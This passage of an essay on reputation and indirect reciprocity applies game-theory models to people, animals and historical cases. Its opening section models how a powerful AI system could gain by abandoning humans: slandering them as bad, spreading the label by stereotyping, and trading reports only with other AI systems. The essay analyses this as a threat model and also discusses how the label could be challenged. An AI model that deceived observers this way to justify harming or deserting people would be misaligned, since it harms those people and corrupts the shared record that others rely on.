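Learning agents can be given such a rule from the start. *The Reciprocity Gradient* uses simple standing in some of its settings because it lets the agents learn through justified defection, which a strict rule would prevent.

A bad name can excuse harm as well as refusal to help. Glynatsi and colleagues extend their analysis to donors who can give up some of their own payoff to harm a recipient, and find stable cooperative rules under which people with good names are supposed to harm people with bad ones. A good name is then worth more, because it protects its owner from attack as well as bringing help.

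The label has to convince only the observers whose later conduct matters to the AI system, chiefly other AI systems and any people who still control something it needs. The thresholds for g determine how many of them it must convince. If a good name is worth 5 and helping costs 1, the system gains by abandoning people under simple standing once more than four in five observers accept that they are bad. Under stern judging, more than two in five is enough. Under image scoring, the label makes no difference, however many observers believe it. The stronger the system, the less it needs others and the less its good name is worth to it. If that value falls below the cost of helping, the system gains by abandoning people even if no observer accepts that they are bad.

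Slandering the recipient works better here than concealing a refusal. Glynatsi and colleagues consider donors who pass off a refusal as help. Under stern judging, with no other errors, these donors would have to fool four in five observers before refusing became worthwhile. Fooling an observer this way only spares the donor a loss of standing for refusing, whereas convincing an observer that the recipient is bad also means that the donor would have lost standing by helping.

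Few humans have ever mistreated an AI system, so the accusation must also spread from those few to everyone. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, model how that can happen. An observer watches one randomly chosen member of a group, judges her, and gives everyone in the group the same reputation. If one person in ten behaves badly towards AI systems, the observer has a one in ten chance of picking such a person and giving every human, including newborns, a bad reputation. Stereotyping takes less effort than keeping track of individuals, and Kawakatsu and colleagues find that it can spread and become hard to dislodge even when it reduces cooperation.

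The accusation can be challenged on its own terms. Under all of the leading eight, refusing someone is wrong only if he had a good reputation at the time. People who shut down an AI system that had attacked them would have committed a justified defection, so an observer has to know what the system had done before he can hold the shutdown against them. Under stern judging and simple standing, a reputation also depends only on the person's latest act, so an old wrong no longer matters once he has behaved well.

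Shared records would make it harder to evade these questions. Kawakatsu and colleagues compare a population in which everyone hears the same verdicts with one in which two groups each pool their opinions separately. In the divided population, people help their own group more, although no one in the model considers group membership when deciding whom to help. This favouritism is strongest under stern judging and does not arise when all opinion is public. AI systems that exchanged reports only with one another would be like one of those groups. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a remedy in which a panel of observers broadcasts a joint verdict. If everyone follows its verdicts, a panel of the right size and strictness can sustain as much cooperation under any of the four rules as stern judging is known for. But a common record protects the weak only as far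 as it is accurate, and an accuser who controls it can spread a false label to everyone at once.

Forgiveness limits how long a label lasts. Someone who mistreated an AI system could recover by helping one with a good name, or under L1 by helping anybody, but people with nothing to give could not recover this way. Sugden's rule would not help either if humans and AI systems had all come to regard one another as bad. They would be in Marietta Leina's trap, where nobody can recover because there is nobody with a good name to help.

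Observers could also discount accusations from those who stand to gain by them, and judge a refusal by the name the recipient had beforehand. The problem doesn't arise in most models, because a recipient's name changes only through his own acts as donor. Murase and Hilbe drop that assumption. They note that bystanders who see a refusal may infer that the recipient was already bad, in which case every refusal helps to justify itself. But bystanders may also sympathise with the person refused and think better of him. If they always did, an agent could use a recipient's bad name to excuse one refusal but not the next.

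Real defectors also gain from that kind of sympathy. Murase and Hilbe find that rules under which people recover quickly from mistakes need a higher benefit to be stable. In the running example, Ben's bad name would now lead to at most one refusal, and half the time he would be a donor again before anyone could refuse him. A good name would be worth 2.5 to him instead of 5, which is still more than the cost of 1 for helping.

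## The view that help shows what the helper is like

People think better of Anna for lending her coat to a freezing child than to a millionaire. Image scoring can't explain this. Under the rules of standing, the difference depends on which of the two has the better reputation. A third view explains it by what the loan reveals about Anna. The millionaire might return the favour, so she could have lent him the coat for selfish reasons. The child can't, so an observer has some reason to think that Anna is kind and would treat the observer kindly too. The observer may then want her as a neighbour or business partner because he expects to gain from dealing with her, not to repay her for the coat.

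### Choosing a partner

Biologists call this partner choice. In *The benefits of being seen to help others* (2021), Roberts, Raihani and colleagues complain that researchers keep confusing it with indirect reciprocity. They use "indirect reciprocity" only when the observer makes a sacrifice to benefit the helper. In partner choice, the observer picks the helper for a relationship that benefits them both.

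They describe partner choice as a process in two stages. People first help others in public, at a loss. Then they choose partners, and the most generous end up with one another, since everybody wants them and they can afford to be choosy. A helper comes out ahead if the better partnership is worth more than she spent. Roberts and colleagues set out the main differences between the two mechanisms:

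| | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the return cost the observer anything? | Yes | No |
| What does the observer respond to? | The helper's past acts | The helper's likely value in future |
| Must the help benefit its recipient? | Yes | No |
| Must people differ in ability or intentions? | Not assumed | Yes |
| Do people compete to help more? | No | Yes |

The case in the top row avoids a difficulty with the donation game, where a third party needs a reputation of his own to protect. An observer choosing a partner doesn't need one, but he must have a use for partners.

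Roberts and colleagues also argue that indirect reciprocity cannot explain giving to charity. It works only if people refuse to help those who have not helped others, and charity donors don't ask what the recipients have given. This slightly overstates the case, since a newborn gets the benefit of the doubt, but the argument does hold for a beggar with a long record of giving nothing. Under partner choice his record is irrelevant, because the observer is judging Anna, who gave to him.

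Roberts and colleagues review several laboratory games with this two-stage design. Players contributed more to a common pool when others could see what they gave, and more still when they knew that partners would choose one another afterwards. The larger contributors got more profitable partnerships. The evidence for either mechanism is thinner outside the laboratory. *Helping in humans and other animals* reports that real-world evidence for indirect reciprocity is lacking. The review accepts that people care about their reputations but finds little to show that others voluntarily reward good ones. Roberts and colleagues think partner choice is the likelier explanation in large societies, where strangers who will never meet again seldom know each other's names. They concede that whether people choose the most cooperative allies seems to depend on context.

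### How giving without return can pay

Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone modelled the most relevant case in 2003. According to Johnstone and Bshary's summary in *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions*, individuals who find helping easier than others do can benefit from helping recipients who cannot reciprocate. Their help shows that they are in good condition, which attracts partners who can reciprocate.

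Suppose that a meal for a beggar costs 1 to a villager with a full granary and 6 to a villager whose granary is nearly empty, and that the partners one attracts by giving it are worth 5. The well-stocked villager gains 4 by feeding the beggar, and the other would lose 1. Only the well-stocked feed beggars, so anyone who sees a villager do it can infer that his granary is full. In general the signal is honest if

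cost to those worth choosing < value of attracting partners < cost to the rest.

This condition does not depend on how much the beggar benefits or on his ability to repay. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* gives a similar model in which observers judge intentions. Patient people are more willing to give something up now for a relationship later, and more likely to return trust, so making a sacrifice to contribute is a sign of patience and trustworthiness. The benefit of the contribution does not appear in any equilibrium condition of that model either, and the results hold even if the contribution benefits nobody.

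On this view, a helper loses no credit when her recipient has nothing to give back, which is good for the weak. But she would get the same credit for burning the food in front of observers, so the view gives her no reason to help the weak instead. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that signalling theory doesn't predict which sacrifices people will make. They mention a possible solution, in which observers first paid attention to signs of cooperativeness that people gave off unintentionally, and people later began to display those signs on purpose. Useful help would then have had an early advantage over wasteful displays.

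The signal may also be specific to the person helped. In *Cooperating to show that you care*, making a sacrifice to help someone shows how much the helper values that particular recipient. If Anna nurses her sick brother, an observer learns that she loves her brother but, on this account, learns much less about how she would treat the observer.

### Why unrepayable help tells observers more

An observer can learn from Anna's act whether she is kind only if kind and calculating people would have acted differently. Suppose half of all possible partners are kind and help nine times in ten, whoever needs it. The other half are calculating and help nine times in ten when the recipient can repay them, but only three times in ten when he can't.

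If the observer sees Anna help a rich neighbour, his estimate of the chance that she is kind stays at 50%. If he sees her help a beggar, it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If he sees her refuse the beggar, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. Her credit for helping the beggar is the gap between the last two figures, 62.5 percentage points, and her credit for helping the neighbour is zero. The result would be the opposite if reputation served only to secure repayment.

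Calculating people can also see that helping makes them look kind. Suppose a firm reputation for kindness is worth 5 more than a firm reputation for selfishness, and helping costs 1. A calculating person then gains by feeding the beggar in public as long as the credit for helping exceeds one fifth. As more calculating people help, helping becomes weaker evidence of kindness, and the credit falls. It reaches one fifth when about four in five of them help. The beggar is then much better off than before, although the help he receives tells observers very little about whether his helpers are kind.

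Observers could avoid this by giving more weight to help that nobody was meant to see, although such help earns credit only if they find out about it. Roberts and colleagues note that an ostentatious helper may reveal that he is after the gains, and that some people hide their good deeds.

### Help given without counting the cost

Observers might also look at how a helper decides. Someone who first asks how much of a burden helping will be may refuse when the burden grows. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, tested whether people use this clue, repeating and extending earlier work by Jordan and colleagues.

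The experimenters recruited British adults online, with 1,306 pairs of players for each of five experiments. In the main experiment on helping, both players saw the outcome of a game between two people, whom the experimenters had invented. One had handed over 10p, the experimenters had tripled it, and the other had kept all 30p. Player A had 10p and could spend part of it to give the cheated person 15p. She knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10p, but she could look up the price, which was always 5p, before deciding.

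Player B then chose how much of his own 10p to entrust to A. The experimenters tripled this as well, and A decided what share to return. For half the pairs, B could take into account whether A had looked up the price. The last column of the table shows what B could expect back for each penny he sent, which is three times the share that A returned.

| What A did | Share of his money B entrusted to her | Share she returned | B's return per penny |
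|---|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking the price | 63.4% | 48.7% | 1.46p |
| Helped after checking | 60.6% | 43.5% | 1.31p |
| Refused after checking | 29.8% | 21.3% | 0.64p |
| Refused without checking | 28.8% | 15.7% | 0.47p |

Whether A helped affected B's trust far more than how A had decided. B trusted helpers about twice as much as refusers, and was right to, since B made money by trusting a helper and lost money by trusting a refuser. The recipient could not repay A, so this is good evidence that such help is a sign of trustworthiness and that strangers act on it.

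The evidence that people place more trust in helpers who don't check the cost first is weaker. Helpers who hadn't checked were in fact more trustworthy, but B's trust in them was under 3 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant in the full sample. Among the participants who had understood the rules best, the difference was 5.6 points and just significant. Players in A's position behaved as if B would care whether they checked. When nobody could see, 78% checked, but only 69% did when B would find out.

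However, helping cost the helpers money. On these averages, a helper who had checked the price received about 18p from B, after tripling, and kept about 10p. After subtracting the 5p she had spent on helping, she was left with about 5p. A refuser who had checked received about 9p and kept 7p. Helpers would have earned the most, about 9p, by returning as small a share as the refusers did. The signal was reliable because few helpers did this, although the rules allowed it.

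In another experiment, A knew what helping would cost her but not how much good it would do, which she could look up. B trusted helpers who looked it up about as much as those who didn't (61.5% against 63.1%), so helpers seem to lose little trust by checking whether their help will work. Punishing the cheat did not raise B's trust in A. B sent about half of his money whether or not A had punished, perhaps because people may punish out of spite as well as fairness.

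### Kindness as bait

Kindness can mislead us about a helper's character in a way that matters when the helper is much stronger than the recipient. Johnstone and Bshary built their model around the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. It prefers to eat their mucus, which hurts them. Clients that don't prey on other fish cannot bite back, so they can only watch how a cleaner treats others and avoid one that bites.

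In the model, a cleaner's temptation to bite is sometimes high and sometimes low. Johnstone and Bshary found a stable outcome in which cleaners help when the temptation is low, at a small cost to themselves, and bite when it is high. They sum up the strategy as "help so that you may gain the opportunity to (profitably) harm". Helping one client attracts another, which the cleaner exploits to recover its cost.

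Their formulas imply that a client can learn little from watching a cleaner. Suppose that a cleaner's temptation switches between high and low with probability 0.4 each round, and that the next client has a 75% chance of seeing any bite. A client then gets a proper cleaning about 53% of the time from a cleaner it has not seen bite, compared with 40% from a known biter. Checking is worthwhile only if the harm from a bite is between two thirds and 1.15 times the benefit of a cleaning. Below this range clients do better to approach every cleaner, and above it to approach none.

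So past kindness may show only that the helper had little to gain from cruelty at the time. Even the powerless clients had some protection, because a cleaner fish needs them to come back. A newborn or a farm animal lacks that protection because it cannot stay away from whoever is in charge of it.

### Cruelty to a cat

How people treat animals is the clearest test of this view in humans. Animals cannot repay kindness, accuse anybody of cruelty, or vote. If people lose standing for treating them badly, fear of the victim is not the reason.

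Immanuel Kant gave a version of the argument in the eighteenth century. He held that people have no duties to animals, because animals are not rational, but that treating animals well helps people practise their duties to humanity. According to students' notes on his lectures, he said that a man who has his faithful dog shot when it can no longer work does the dog no wrong but damages his own kindness. He also said that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. He illustrated this with Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, in which a boy who torments a dog grows up to be a murderer.

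Kant claimed that cruelty to animals makes a person worse. For an observer choosing a partner, it is enough that people who are cruel to animals also tend to be cruel to humans, even if the cruelty to animals did not change them. The two ideas have different implications for slaughtermen. If killing animals hardens people, it should harden those who do it for a living. If it only reveals callousness, a slaughterman's work reveals little about him, because he has an ordinary reason to do it. Kant thought that killing animals hardens people, and he repeated a story that butchers in England could not sit on juries.

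Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, tested directly whether people read character from cruelty to an animal. They asked 68 students to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. In a rage, one man beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the man who beat his girlfriend) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat), with 4 meaning no difference.

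Participants leaned towards the man who beat his girlfriend when asked whose action was more immoral (average 3.04). But they leaned towards the man who beat the cat on questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic or less likely to feel sorry for the homeless (average 4.47). About three quarters of participants showed this difference between their judgments of the act and of the person.

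People may judge cases differently when they compare them side by side, so Tannenbaum and colleagues ran another study in which 273 adults each judged only one man, on either his act or his character. Scores were out of 100, and higher scores meant harsher judgments.

| | Beat his girlfriend | Beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the act? | 80 | 73 |
| How bad is his character? | 51 | 61 |

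Participants thought the harm to the cat was less wrong, but they thought worse of the man who had done it. These results are hard to reconcile with any rule under which observers only grade acts, since such a rule would give the worse reputation to the man who did the worse thing. They also don't fit the idea that harm to the weak counts for less.

Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research in which cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial and illegal behaviour, but they did not set out to explain why it seems so revealing. A likelier explanation than rarity is that the girlfriend had provoked the man and the cat had not. If so, participants were responding to the victim's innocence as well as its weakness, and the study can't separate the two. People do learn more from unusual acts, and the students thought beating a cat was less common than beating a girlfriend, but those who thought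 it rarer did not judge the man's character more harshly. Participants also did not have to choose either man as a partner, and the character questions were mostly about empathy, which is only part of what people want in a partner.

In a further study, Tannenbaum and colleagues did give participants a choice, asking 81 adults to pick a chief executive for a manufacturer. One candidate wanted a salary of $2 million, and the other wanted $1 million plus a $40,000 signing bonus. When the bonus was cash, participants preferred the cheaper candidate. When it was a marble table, they leaned towards the more expensive candidate, and more so if the table was to be engraved with the cheaper candidate's portrait. They were willing to give up almost a million dollars of the company's money to avoid a man because of what they inferred about him from his request.

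### A footballer and his sponsors

The case of Kurt Zouma shows how this works when real partners have to choose. In February 2022 a video spread of Zouma, a French defender at the London football club West Ham United, kicking and slapping his pet cat. West Ham fined him two weeks' wages, which newspapers put at £250,000. Adidas ended its sponsorship of him, and the insurer Vitality suspended its sponsorship of the club. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, took his cats away. In June, after he pleaded guilty, a court sentenced him to 180 hours of community service and banned him from keeping cats for five years.

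The cat could not tell anyone what Zouma did, so he lost his reputation only because his own family recorded it. The court would have sentenced him whatever his partners thought of him. The sponsors' decisions fit partner choice better, because a sponsor pays for a player's good name, and a player the public has just judged cruel has little to offer.

West Ham had different needs. The club played Zouma the day after the video appeared, while the crowd booed him, and made him captain in 2023. Roberts and colleagues observe that people want partners who are both able and willing to benefit them. Zouma's treatment of the cat had no bearing on how well he could defend, and West Ham already knew how he treated his teammates. Treating the cat well would have earned him a lot of credit with Adidas but little with West Ham. The weak can expect more protection from observers who are still learning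 what someone is like than from those who already know, or who want him for a skill.

### Farm animals and vegetarians

If people judged character by the suffering someone causes, eating meat should damage a person's standing far more than kicking a cat. Farmers raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, many of them in close confinement, and most people who pay for this lose no standing. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, describe meat-eating as a normal habit that their participants had practised since early childhood with few qualms.

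People who refuse to take part may gain only a little credit for it. Minson and Monin asked 47 meat-eating students to rate the morality of various groups from −3 to +3, and to write down three words they associated with vegetarians. The students rated vegetarians 0.53 on average and non-vegetarians 0.21, but 47% of them wrote at least one negative word about vegetarians. Nearly all of these words described social character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying", and a few were about looking thin or pale.

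Minson and Monin traced the hostility to the students' belief that vegetarians looked down on them. The students expected vegetarians to rate themselves at 2.02 and meat-eaters at −0.87. That gap was about nine times as wide as the gap in the students' own ratings of the two groups. The wider the gap they expected, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

To test whether this expectation caused the hostility, Minson and Monin gave questionnaires to 255 other meat-eaters. Some considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the others did so afterwards. The first group rated vegetarians slightly more negatively, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale of negativity. The difference is small, but it came from four short questions. The first group also expressed slightly less support for eating meat, which suggests that imagining vegetarians'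 judgment affected their views on meat even as it made them like vegetarians less.

Later work found stronger dislike. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) report a 2017 study by MacInnis and Hodson in which meat-eaters' attitudes to vegetarians and vegans were at least as negative as their attitudes to common targets of prejudice. They were also more negative than attitudes to people who avoid foods for medical or religious reasons, whose refusal implies nothing about the people who eat those foods.

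Partner choice can accommodate this if people want partners who are kind and who will also think well of them. An observer may recognise a vegetarian's kindness to animals, but she might judge him at every meal. So helping the weak earns less standing when it makes the observer's own conduct look worse.

### Which animals count

An observer learns about character from an act only if kind and callous people differ in how often they do it. Suppose again that half of possible partners are kind, and the rest are callous. If 95% of each group eats meat, seeing a man eat a pork chop leaves the chance that he is kind at 50%. If 0.1% of kind people and 5% of callous people would ever kick a cat, seeing him do it cuts that chance to about 2%. The amount of suffering doesn't affect either estimate, even though the pig may have suffered more than the cat.

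This also makes sense of what Tannenbaum and colleagues found about rarity. Observers learn nothing about a person's character from an act that is equally rare among kind and callous people. What matters is how much more common the act is in one group than in the other, and that depends largely on custom. A man who slaughters a cow for beef loses no standing in Texas but may lose a great deal in much of India, because a decent person might well do it in Texas but would not in those parts of India. Motive matters for the same reason. Farmers and diners have an ordinary motive for wanting the animal dead, so observers need not suppose that they enjoy its pain, whereas nobody could find such a motive for what Zouma did.

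When custom changes, the credit an act earns changes too. If half of kind people gave up meat while callous people kept eating it, the chance that a meat-eater was kind would fall to 34%, and the chance that an abstainer was kind would rise to 91%. Abstaining would then earn 57 points of credit, up from none, and calculating people would have a reason to abstain too. Something like this may have happened with bear-baiting, a popular entertainment in England for centuries before Parliament banned it in 1835. Anyone who staged it there today would find it hard to get a job or a sponsor.

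However, this kind of credit cannot start the change. While everybody mistreats an animal, mistreating it reveals nothing about a person's character. The first people to stop have other reasons, and they may get more resentment than credit. The view therefore predicts strong protection for those whom decent people already treat well, and very little for those whom everyone, including the observer, is used to harming.

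## The view that standing is kept among those who can repay

On a fourth view, people care how a man treats those they know, need or might need, and care little how he treats anyone else. On this view, he gets almost no credit for helping an outsider, and he can harm outsiders and keep his good name. A gang of robbers can keep order among its members in much the same way. Each man gets his share of the loot, nobody steals from a comrade, and anyone who cheats the gang loses his place in it. How the robbers treat travellers doesn't affect any of this.

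### Theft that nobody minds

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) give the formal version of this view in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*. They begin with villagers on Yasawa, a small Fijian island, who gather at least once a week to clean the village, build or prepare a feast. In experiments, these villagers share money about as equally as people in Western countries do, but they rarely pay to punish someone who shares unfairly. Instead, when a man keeps missing communal work, people gossip about him, and then somebody, often with an old grudge, steals his crops. The village normally investigates thefts, but it ignores this one.

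Bhui and colleagues call this negative indirect reciprocity. In the donation game, a person with a bad reputation loses other people's help, but here he loses their protection, so justified defection includes robbing him as well as refusing to help him.

They think this form came first in human evolution, partly because it demands less of observers. People can recognize a refusal to help only if they agree on who should have helped, but anyone can see that food is missing. In their model, people therefore notice when a man kicks a beggar but not when he walks past one, and they hold the kick against him only if the beggar has a good reputation.

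Every player has a good or a bad name. In some rounds, each player can steal from another, in which case the thief gains t and the victim loses d. A player who steals from someone with a good name gets a bad one. Stealing from someone with a bad name has no effect on the thief's name, and neither does passing up a theft, because nobody notices. In the remaining rounds, a share p of the total, each player can earn a good name by contributing c towards something the group values, such as a feast.

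Bhui and colleagues compare four types of player. The table shows what each type earns when almost all players are of the first type, t is 1, d is 5, c is 3, half the rounds are chances to contribute and nobody makes mistakes. It leaves out the benefit of the feasts, which everyone shares.

| Type | Robs people with good names | Contributes | Theft round | Contribution round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
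| Reputational cooperator | No | Yes | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defector | Yes | No | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Stingy type | No | No | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Mafioso | Yes | Yes | −1.5 | −3 | −2.25 |

The defector gains 1 by stealing, but he always has a bad name, so somebody always steals from him. The stingy type loses 5 without gaining anything. The mafioso robs everybody and then buys back his good name with the next feast, so he has a bad name only half the time. Reputational cooperators do best, and in general they can hold out against defectors if

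(1 − p)(d − t) > pc.

The left side is a defector's average loss from theft, and the right side is what he saves by not contributing. Cooperators can also hold out against mafiosos only if d exceeds t/(1 − p). In the example, mafiosos do better than cooperators when more than four in five rounds are chances to contribute, because a mafioso can then restore his reputation almost as soon as he loses it.

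### Three stages

Bhui and colleagues describe three stages through which such a system could have developed. In the first, nobody tries to improve their reputation, and bad reputations recover only by luck. Contribution rounds hardly exist, so p is near zero and the condition reduces to d > t, which requires only that theft hurt the victim more than it profits the thief. That is usually true when the strong rob the sick or the old, so the system can limit such theft.

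In the second stage, people discover that they can improve their reputations by doing what others like, which could be almost anything. In the example, a feast costing 3 survives even if nobody enjoys it, because avoiding theft is worth it. A feast costing 6 survives only if contributors tend to be grouped together and so get back enough of the benefit. Bhui and colleagues think it is a strength that the model allows for harmful customs, because people have kept up many of them, such as eating dead relatives, which spread the brain disease kuru. They expect competition between groups to favour useful customs in the long run.

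By the third stage, people also think worse of anyone who fails to contribute, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. Defectors already have bad reputations, so the new penalty falls mostly on cooperators whose contributions went unnoticed. If observers miss one contribution in ten, the difference between d and t must be about a ninth larger than before to sustain cooperation.

### Who has a good name

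Bhui and colleagues define people with good names as those with enough friends, allies or connections that harming them has consequences for whoever does it. Someone who lacks these connections can therefore have a bad name without having done anything wrong. They point out that the model's mechanism works even if nobody means to enforce a norm, because people exploit "friendless, low-status victims" when they can get away with it. They suggest that schoolyard bullying may follow the same pattern.

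Suppose a stranger with no friends settles in the village. A villager who robs him gains 1 and keeps her good reputation. If she spares him, she gives up the 1 and her reputation doesn't improve, because nobody notices a theft that didn't happen. Bhui and colleagues leave players who never rob anyone out of their main analysis, because reputational cooperators always do at least as well.

Old or sick villagers with friends are much safer, but this assumes that every player is equally exposed to theft. A chief whose guards stop most thieves would lose 5 from a bad name only when a thief gets past them. If that happens in fewer than one theft round in five, he gains by robbing everyone, including villagers with good names.

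The Yasawa evidence supports only part of this. The men whose crops were stolen belonged to the village and had earned their bad names by shirking. The claim that people will also tolerate the robbery of someone who never had a chance to earn a name comes from the definition of a good name. Societies with explicit codes of honour offer a better test, because their members said openly whose treatment mattered.

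### Honour among equals

In *The Mask of Obedience* (1988), the historian Bertram Wyatt-Brown describes honour as power seen through reputation and rank, where rank depends on things like sex, skin colour, wealth and family rather than merit. He adds that having no kin and no friends is a mark of disgrace in all honour cultures. People without kin or friends are also the ones whom anyone can rob in the model.

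Under duelling codes, a gentleman who insulted another gentleman owed him satisfaction, and one who refused a proper challenge could lose his place in society. He owed a tradesman or servant no such thing, and would have lowered himself by fighting one. If a man of lower rank insulted him, he was expected to use a whip or a stick. In 1856, Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts gave a speech insulting a relative of Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina. Brooks chose not to challenge Sumner to a duel, partly because a challenge would have acknowledged him as an equal. Instead he beat Sumner with a cane at his desk in the Senate. Northerners were outraged, but admirers in the South sent Brooks new canes, and his constituents re-elected him.

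Gentlemen in eighteenth-century England treated debts in a similar way. They paid their gambling losses at once, although no court would have made them, but let their tailors wait years for money that a court would have awarded. A tailor's opinion of a gentleman had little effect on his standing among the men he gambled with.

Medieval knights usually held captured knights for ransom, while common soldiers were often killed on the spot. After the battle of Poitiers in 1356, Edward the Black Prince waited at table on his prisoner, King John of France. Fourteen years later his army sacked Limoges. The chronicler Jean Froissart wrote that the prince ignored men, women and children who knelt and begged for mercy, and softened only when he saw three French knights fighting well. Froissart put the dead at more than three thousand, though modern historians think the true number was far lower. Froissart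 pitied the victims but still presented the prince as a model of chivalry.

Reputation only partly explains ransom. A captive knight was worth far more money than a captive archer, so a captor who cared nothing for his reputation would have made the same choice. Captors also knew that they might be captured themselves one day. Still, the written code covered more people than knights protected in practice, since it also required them to defend widows and orphans. Froissart's pity suggests that people did take that ideal seriously, though it did the prince little harm.

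### Honour in the slaveholding South

Abd-al-Rahman Ibrahima lost his standing when he was taken from one circle of honour into another. Wyatt-Brown tells how Ibrahima, a cavalry commander and the son of a West African ruler, fell into an ambush and ended up in Natchez, on the Mississippi, in 1788. Thomas Foster, a small farmer, paid $930 for him and another man. Ibrahima managed to tell Foster that his family would pay a ransom in cattle and other valuables. In a war between European nobles, such an offer could have won his release. But Foster wanted a labourer and had no dealings with Ibrahima's father, so he had Ibrahima's long hair cut off and put him to work.

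Ibrahima refused, took several whippings and ran away to the woods. After some weeks he came back, knelt before Foster's wife and put her foot on his neck, the traditional West African sign of unconditional surrender. His own people, the Fulani, made a similar distinction between masters and slaves. They had enslaved many of their neighbours and described slaves as coarse, irresponsible and shameless.

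Wyatt-Brown writes that in the South all whites shared honour, in contrast to the shame of all blacks. The sociologist Orlando Patterson went further in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He counted the loss of honour as part of what made someone a slave, along with subjection to violence and the loss of any recognised claim on parents or ancestors, and he argued that masters gained honour from their slaves' degradation. If he is right, a master could not only harm an outsider without losing standing but also gain standing by doing so.

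Southern families closely guarded the honour of white women. Yet according to a review of Wyatt-Brown's earlier book *Southern Honor* in the *New York Review of Books*, sexual relations with enslaved women did little harm to a white man's honour, as long as he owned them. The review also notes that Wyatt-Brown deliberately left the role of honour in slavery out of that book, so it is weaker evidence on this question than its title suggests.

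Lynda Morgan objected to Wyatt-Brown's picture in a 1983 review in Southern Changes. She argued that slaves were "hardly social ciphers", that they kept a sense of their own worth behind a show of obedience, and that their attitudes affected their masters' honour. This is a difficulty for the simplest form of the view, because a master who wanted deference wanted something only the slave could give, and so cared what the slave did. But he could get a show of deference with a whip, and a slave's private contempt did not stop other planters from dealing with him.

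### What the neighbours in Baltimore minded

The best evidence against the view comes from Frederick Douglass, who as a child was a slave on a Maryland plantation and then in Baltimore. In his *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), he wrote that a city slave was almost a free man compared with a slave on a plantation. He said that city masters were ashamed to be known as cruel, and that only a desperate one would let neighbours who owned no slaves hear the cries of a slave he was whipping. Above all, every city slaveholder was "anxious to have it known of him, that he feeds his slaves well", and Douglass thought that most of them did.

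So masters did gain standing by how they treated people who could not repay them, or at least lost it by starving them. The slaves did not have to complain, because neighbours could hear them and see how thin they were.

Douglass explained in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855) why the same restraint failed elsewhere in the state. He called public opinion an unfailing restraint on cruelty wherever it could reach, but it could not reach the home plantation of Colonel Edward Lloyd, which lay far from any town or main road. Lloyd owned nearly all the surrounding farms, and his friends owned the rest. His own boats carried the produce to Baltimore, and every man aboard except the captain was his slave. On other plantations white craftsmen sometimes protested at what they saw, but on Lloyd's the blacksmiths and carpenters were slaves too. The plantation's public consisted only of slaveholders,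 overseers and the slaves themselves.

Douglass wrote that the opinion of Lloyd's slaveholding neighbours must "increase and intensify" the wrongs done to the slave, because public opinion seldom differs much from public practice. Neighbours who whipped their own slaves had no reason to think less of Lloyd, and some were said to be harsher than he was.

Suppose a master saves 1 unit by underfeeding a slave, and a good reputation is worth 5 units to him. He will feed the slave properly if more than one in five of the people whose good opinion he needs would find out and mind. That was plausible in Baltimore, but around Lloyd's plantation hardly anyone who found out would have minded.

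This suggests a narrower version of the view. The opinions of other free people restrained masters, who needed them as neighbours, customers or friends. In that sense standing did stay among those who could repay. But those people could still care about others who could not repay, and in Baltimore some of them cared about slaves. In the terms of Bhui and colleagues, feeding slaves had become one of the costly acts a slaveholder could use to keep a good name.

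### What opinion left alone

Even in Baltimore, not all slaveholders showed this restraint. Thomas Hamilton's wife, who lived across the street from Douglass, whipped two enslaved young women, Henrietta and Mary, nearly every hour of the day. She kept them half-starved, and Douglass saw Mary, who was about fourteen, compete with pigs for scraps in the street. He was in the house almost daily, so the cruelty was no secret. The risk of a bad name could protect slaves only if their master feared it.

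People also judged masters more on how they fed their slaves than on whether they denied them freedom. Douglass's mistress in Baltimore, Mrs Auld, began teaching him to read. Her husband stopped her, on the grounds that a slave who could read would become unmanageable and lose his value. He could tell her that the law was on his side. A master could thus refuse a slave anything that might help him escape and still be known as a kind man who fed his slaves well.

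In New Orleans a crowd went much further and nearly demolished the house of Delphine LaLaurie, a rich woman from a powerful family, according to *Delphine Lalaurie* in 64 Parishes. Rumours had circulated for years about her treatment of slaves. On 10 April 1834 a fire at the house led to the discovery of seven enslaved people whom she had starved, tortured and chained. The crowd that gathered grew angrier as the day went on and the sheriff arrested nobody. LaLaurie escaped by carriage and schooner and lived the rest of her life in Paris.

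Repayment does not explain this, because the victims could do nothing for the crowd, and the people who wrecked the house gained only some satisfaction. Their attack is strong evidence that people will punish cruelty to the powerless, at least when it is extreme and they have seen the results.

According to accounts from the 1830s, an inquiry before the fire had found LaLaurie guilty of illegal cruelty to nine slaves. The state took them away and sold them, but her relatives bought them and secretly sold them back to her. Guests kept coming to her dinners. Other French-speaking residents defended her against suspicions that came mostly from Americans, with whom they were at odds. A lawyer sent a young law student to warn her, and the student came away indignant that anyone could doubt so charming a woman.

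After destroying the house, the crowd meant to search the homes of other owners suspected of cruelty. They gave up the plan when the black population's shouts of triumph made them fear an uprising, because punishing cruel slaveholders now seemed to threaten slaveholding itself. Instead, the gentlemen of the city formed a patrol to guard against an uprising and sent the suspected owners a circular warning that people were watching them.

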